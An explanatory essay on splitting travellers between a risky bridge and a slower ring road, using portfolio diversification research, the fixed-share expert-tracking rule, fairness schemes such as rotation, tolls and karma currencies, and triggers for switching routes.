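A planner that advises each person separately may assume that anyone can use the exit. It then estimates that the bridge will take 31.5 minutes on average and sends all 1,000 people there. That estimate would be right for a single driver, but the group averages 39.9 minutes.

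Telling everyone the exit's capacity wouldn't solve the problem. With 1,000 people on the bridge, each has a 30% chance of getting off in time and an average trip of 39.9 minutes, so nobody gains by moving to the ring road. Disclosing capacity worked in the freight simulation because agents could avoid carriers that were already full, but here the exit fills only after people have chosen.

The planner should send all 1,000 people over the bridge if the closure probability p is below 1/9, or 11.1%, and only 300 if it is above. A further bridge user gains 10(1 − p) minutes and loses 80p, which are equal at that threshold. A planner that is sure p is above 11.1% needs to know the exit's capacity more than the exact value of p. If it is unsure of the capacity, the exact value of p also matters. At p = 15%, one person too many on the bridge loses 3.5 expected minutes and one too few loses 8.5,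 so the planner should lean towards the bridge. At p = 50%, the losses are 35 and 5, so it should lean towards the ring road.

### Who gets the slower route?

Under the best plan, 300 people average 31.5 minutes and 700 take 40. The 700 average only 0.1 minutes more than if everyone used the bridge, and they avoid the risk of a two-hour trip. But the other 300 get all the time savings.

The planner could hide this by telling the 700 that the ring road is their fastest route. On most days that would be false, and they could find out by checking another app. People who feel deceived may ignore the planner's advice when the bridge is closed. The planner could instead tell them honestly that the ring road usually takes 10 minutes longer and explain why it recommends that route. But each person could still save about 8.5 minutes on average by taking the bridge, so the planner also has to give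 people a reason to follow the advice.

A planner could make an unequal division fairer by having people take turns. *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair by eliminating price-of-anarchy* (Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three drivers who each take 5 minutes if they choose for themselves. With coordination, two of them could take 3 minutes and the third 6. If they rotate, each driver has two fast days and one slow day, and averages 4 minutes. For the 1,000 travellers, the planner could give each person the bridge on three days out of ten. Everyone would then average 37.45 minutes, about two and a half minutes less than if they all used the bridge.

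Real networks need longer cycles. In a simulation of Barcelona, rotation saved 670 vehicle-hours compared with drivers choosing for themselves. The median cycle took 11 days, but 5% took more than 90. Hoffmann and colleagues also tested a simpler rule that each day gives the longer routes to those who have had the fastest trips so far. In Barcelona and two other networks, less than 7% of the initial inequality remained after 10 days. Hoffmann and colleagues argue for reporting the results to drivers, so that they can see they save time by taking part. Taking turns works for commuters, but someone who makes the trip once may get the slow route and never have a turn on the fast one.

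Rotation also ignores urgency. A traveller may have a job interview on a ring-road day and nothing urgent on a bridge day. If the planner asks who is in a hurry, everyone has a reason to say they are. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi et al., 2025) cites a theorem by Hylland about one-off allocations without money. If a rule leaves no way to make someone better off without making someone else worse off, and people never gain by lying, then it must amount to picking people at random and letting them choose in turn.

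A toll can reveal who is in a hurry, because the faster route costs money. Suppose everyone values a minute at 20 cents. A toll of $1.70 cancels the bridge's expected advantage of 8.5 minutes. If 300 people pay it and the planner divides the $510 equally among all 1,000, each receives 51 cents, worth 2.55 minutes. Everyone is then as well off as under rotation, and someone in a hurry can always buy a place.

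In practice, a minute isn't worth the same amount of money to everyone, so a charge may leave people with low incomes on the ring road every day. Critics have nicknamed toll lanes on American highways "Lexus lanes". Elokda and colleagues write that the public can strongly resist such charges. The economist William Vickrey first developed congestion pricing for New York's subway in 1952, but Manhattan began charging drivers only in January 2025, at a peak price of $9 instead of the $15 first proposed.

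Elokda and colleagues propose a currency called karma, which people can't trade. Travellers bid karma for the faster lanes each day. The highest bidders get in, and the system redistributes what they pay, so a person who gives way today can bid more on an urgent day. *Urgency-aware Optimal Routing in Repeated Games through Artificial Currencies* (2020) instead uses simple payments for commuters with two routes. *Urgency-aware Routing in Single Origin-destination Itineraries through Artificial Currencies* (2023) lets travellers earn karma on less comfortable routes and forbids debt. In the bridge example, the planner could charge 7 units for the bridge and pay 3 for the ring road. The payments balance when 300 people take the bridge, and each person can afford it about three days in ten. Fixed prices don't stop 500 people from choosing the bridge on the same morning, but an auction can limit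 the number to 300.

A planner can also include fairness in its routing objective. *Routing Guidance for Emerging Transportation Systems with Improved Dynamic Trip Equity* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulation of 1,000 vehicles in Boston. The paper's measure of equity improved by about 11.4% compared with giving every vehicle its shortest route.

A planner can change the roads instead of giving different people different advice. *A computational framework for quantifying route diversification in road networks* simulated lower speed limits on highways and ring roads, which increased the variety of near-fastest routes in most of the 56 cities. Halving the limits produced the largest gains, but Mumbai gained nothing. Moderate reductions had little effect on travel times. But slowing traffic would be wasteful in the bridge example. For 700 people to choose the ring road voluntarily,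 the bridge would have to take 40 minutes even when open, and nobody would save any time. The planner could return the money from a toll to the travellers, unlike the time lost to slower traffic.

### Equal shares

A planner that knows neither p nor the exit's capacity could send half the travellers each way. Compared with sending everyone to the bridge, this saves 71% as much time as the best plan when p = 15%. When p = 2%, the best plan sends everyone to the bridge, and an even split makes the average trip about 4 minutes longer.

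Investors have a similar choice. They can estimate each asset's average return and how the returns move together, then calculate the portfolio with the best balance of return and risk. Or they can put 1/N of their money into each of N assets. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 optimizing models with equal weights on seven datasets. None of the models consistently beat equal weights on Sharpe ratio, trading volume, or the risk-free return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio.

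A draft of the study, *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), illustrates the cause with two assets that each have an average return of 8% a year and a standard deviation of 20%. Their returns have a correlation of 0.99, and the best portfolio holds half of each. If an investor mistakenly estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the optimizer puts 635% of the money into the first asset and −535% into the second, which means selling the second short to buy more of the first.

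The losses were also large with real data. For portfolios of American industry sectors, the optimized weights would have had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38 if investors had known the average returns and covariances over the whole period. With estimates from the preceding ten years, the ratio was 0.08, compared with 0.19 for equal weights.

DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data the basic optimizing model needs. Let S be the monthly Sharpe ratio of the truly best portfolio and E that of equal weights. If only the average returns are unknown and investors estimate them from M months of data, equal weights do better on average when

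S² − E² < N/M.

The left side measures what investors lose by not optimizing, and the right side measures what they lose through estimation errors. With values based on the US stock market (S = 0.15 and E = 0.12), optimizing 25 assets requires about 3,090 months of data, or 257 years, to beat equal weights. Optimizing 50 assets requires twice as much. If the best portfolio is much better than equal weights (S = 0.40 and E = 0.20), 208 months are enough for 25 assets. Somewhat more data is needed if the covariances are also unknown. The calculation assumes that returns follow the same distribution throughout, which is hard to believe over 257 years.

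Yuan and Zhou (2023), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, used a different formula and obtained similar figures of 3,205 months for 25 assets and 6,410 for 50. They also proved that if a single common factor drives returns and the remaining risks average out, the Sharpe ratio of an equally weighted portfolio approaches the best possible value as the number of assets grows.

### Replies in defence of optimization

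*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) blames the poor results of optimized portfolios on the forecasts. Forecasts based on returns over a short recent period can be implausible, and no optimizer can correct that. In the paper's tests, optimized portfolios usually beat equal weights when they used simple estimates based on longer periods. Their 2025 note with the same title says that the studies favouring equal weights had extrapolated five years of returns. However, the main tests by DeMiguel and colleagues used ten.

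*In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) found that investors with even modest forecasting ability benefit substantially from optimizing. Having more assets to choose from helps these investors, whereas in the formula above it increases estimation error.

*Optimal vs. Naive Diversification in the Cryptocurrencies Market* (Chen and Cai, 2025) reviews work by others who questioned the design of the comparison or combined the two approaches. Kirby and Ostdiek found that, before trading costs, optimized portfolios beat equal weights on most of the same datasets if they aimed for the same expected return as equal weights. Tu and Zhou found that mixing equal and optimized weights beat using either alone. In Chen and Cai's tests on cryptocurrencies, most portfolios that used only estimates of risk beat equal weights, while those that also used estimates of returns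 did not.

Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the original comparison and found that equal weights are still hard to beat. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) points out that equal weights can beat an estimated portfolio and still be far from the best possible one. So the evidence is against trusting noisy estimates of returns, but optimizing with better information could still work.

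*When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that equal weights have the lowest variance exactly when every row of the covariance matrix has the same sum, so that each option has the same covariance with the equal-weight mix. In the paper's tests on forecasts of US stock returns, weights close to equal worked well one month ahead, but optimized weights did better one and two years ahead.

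The condition fails if some options share an exposure and others don't. Suppose the same storm closes two bridges, while a tunnel has an equal but independent risk of closing. Sending a third of the people along each route exposes two thirds of them to the storm. Sending a quarter over each bridge and half through the tunnel lowers the variance of the total loss by 10%. A planner should therefore count separate exposures before dividing people equally.

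An investor who owns 25 assets gets the average of all 25 returns, but a traveller gets the result of only one route. Dividing people among routes protects the group from a shared disaster, and the planner has to spread the remaining losses by rotating people among routes or compensating those who lose.

### The fixed-share rule

A planner can also change the shares over time as it observes results. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, studied how to do almost as well as someone who knows in advance which option is best in each stretch of time. Their fixed-share rule gives every option a weight, which a planner can use as the share of people it sends there. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, write the rule in two steps. If w is an option's weight, L its latest loss and n the number of options, then

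v = w·e^(−ηL) / (sum of w·e^(−ηL) over all options)

new w = (1 − α)v + α/n.

The first step moves weight from options with large losses to options with small ones, and a larger η makes this shift faster. The second step takes a small share α of all the weight and divides it equally among the n options, so no option's weight falls below α/n.

Suppose a planner uses this rule for the bridge and the ring road, and nobody can divert during a closure. The planner chooses η so that each 10 minutes of travel halves a route's weight, and sets α to 2%. The bridge stays open for a long period and has about 98% of the weight when it closes.

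| | Bridge | Ring road |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the morning of the closure | 98% | 2% |
| Travel time that day | 120 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Weight after the first step | 16% | 84% |
| Weight after the second step | 17% | 83% |

The bridge took 80 minutes longer than the ring road, so the first step halves the bridge's weight eight more times, which reduces it by a factor of 256 relative to the ring road's. The planner sends 83% of people to the ring road the next morning and 99% the morning after.

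Without the second step, the ring road's weight relative to the bridge's would halve on every open day. After 100 open days, the ring road would take 13 closed days to regain the larger weight, and after 1,000 open days, about 125. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors* (Bousquet and Warmuth, 2002) describes a variant that returns some weight to options that did well in the past instead of spreading it equally. This helps when there are many options but only a few are ever best. With 1,000 routes and α at 2%, equal division gives each route only 0.002%. If the bridge had nearly all the weight on half of the past days, a version that averages past weights would give it about 1%, so it would recover faster after reopening.

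While the bridge is open, the fixed-share rule adds 0.2 minutes to the average trip, because 2% of people take a route that is 10 minutes slower. In return, if 1,000 people travel each day, 20 of them take the ring road, so the planner has recent travel times for both routes, while a single driver who always takes the bridge has them only for the bridge.

If the bridge closes once for 100 days in a period of 1,000, people travel on average about 0.4 minutes longer per day than they would under a planner that knew the closing and reopening dates in advance. The general guarantee by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues is much weaker because it has to hold for every possible sequence of travel times between 30 and 120 minutes. For two routes and two changes in 1,000 days, it limits the average extra travel time to about 9.5 minutes per person per day.

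The rule can't help the 98% who take the bridge on the first day, and it keeps sending 1% of people there for as long as the closure lasts. If the closure is known, the planner should stop recommending the bridge and restore its share on the day it reopens.

### Reversible choices and exit triggers

Switching is harder for people who have bought a house or signed a long contract, so it can be worth paying more for a choice that is easy to reverse. Suppose leaving a house costs an owner $20,000 and a tenant $4,000. If there is a 1% chance each year of a closure that would make them move, being able to leave cheaply is worth $160 a year. If there is a 10% chance each year of having to move for any reason, it is worth $1,600 a year. A reversible choice also protects people against events they never thought of, if leaving would help.

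People also need to decide when to leave, ideally before the losses begin. Suppose the owner loses $1,000 for every month of a closure and doesn't know how long it will last. The owner could move once the accumulated loss equals the $20,000 cost of moving, which happens after 20 months. If the bridge reopens after five months, the owner has lost $5,000, the smallest possible loss. If the closure lasts six years, the owner loses $40,000, compared with $20,000 for moving at once and $72,000 for staying. Under this rule, the total never exceeds twice the smallest loss possible in hindsight.

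If the authorities announce on the first day that the bridge will be closed for six years, the owner has no need to wait and should move straight away. A good trigger therefore responds to news about the condition as well as to the losses it has caused.

A planner that measures only travel times needs a trigger that distinguishes a lasting change from a bad day. Suppose bridge trips average 30 minutes with a standard deviation of 6, and the planner is meant to switch to the valley road if the bridge's average rises above the valley road's 36 minutes. If it reacts to a single trip over 36 minutes, about one ordinary trip in six will cause a false alarm. If it uses the average of nine trips, the false alarm rate falls to about 0.1% per check. When roadworks raise the true average to 40 minutes, the planner will detect the change about 98% of the time once it has nine trips under the new conditions.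 A single trip is enough to detect a closure that raises the time to 120 minutes.

Giving all 1,000 travellers the same trigger for leaving can create a new problem, because if they all head for the exit at once, only 300 get through. A planner can reduce the crowding by deciding in advance who leaves first.

### When is fast switching enough?

If everyone hears about a closure before leaving home and the ring road has room for all of them, they can take the ring road that day, so the planner doesn't need to split them between routes.

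If the news comes only after the first delayed trip, the length of closures matters. Suppose the bridge is open half the time and nobody can use the exit.

| Pattern of closures | Always the bridge | Switch after the first delayed trip | Always the ring road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trips open, then 100 closed | 75 | 35.4 | 40 |
| Open or closed at random on each trip | 75 | No reliable gain from switching | 40 |

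The middle column applies only if travellers learn immediately when the bridge reopens. With long closures, they are delayed on one trip and then avoid the delay on the next 99. With random closures, yesterday's delay doesn't help predict today's, so the planner has to choose a route in advance. Lasting regimes make the risk hard to estimate from past data but make switching more useful.

Travellers lose more time on the bridge if they are slower to notice a closure. Each delayed trip takes 80 minutes longer than the ring road, and each trip over the open bridge saves 10 minutes. Travellers who need d delayed trips to notice a closure therefore save time by using the bridge only if they make more than 8d trips over it between closures. That means more than 8 trips if they notice after one delayed trip, and more than 80 if they notice after ten.

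Switching can also cost more than it saves. Chen and Cai compared estimates that adapt to recent market conditions with simple averages over past data. The adaptive estimates performed worse because they caused more trading without improving the choice of assets or reducing risk. A penalty on trading helped the adaptive risk estimates catch up.

Hedging in advance is still necessary if the first loss is unacceptable, as when a bridge collapses with people on it. It may also be needed to keep an alternative in business, like the ferry that lost its passengers to the bridge. If a buyer gives a backup supplier 5% of its orders at a price 10% above the usual one, the buyer's total costs rise by 0.5%.
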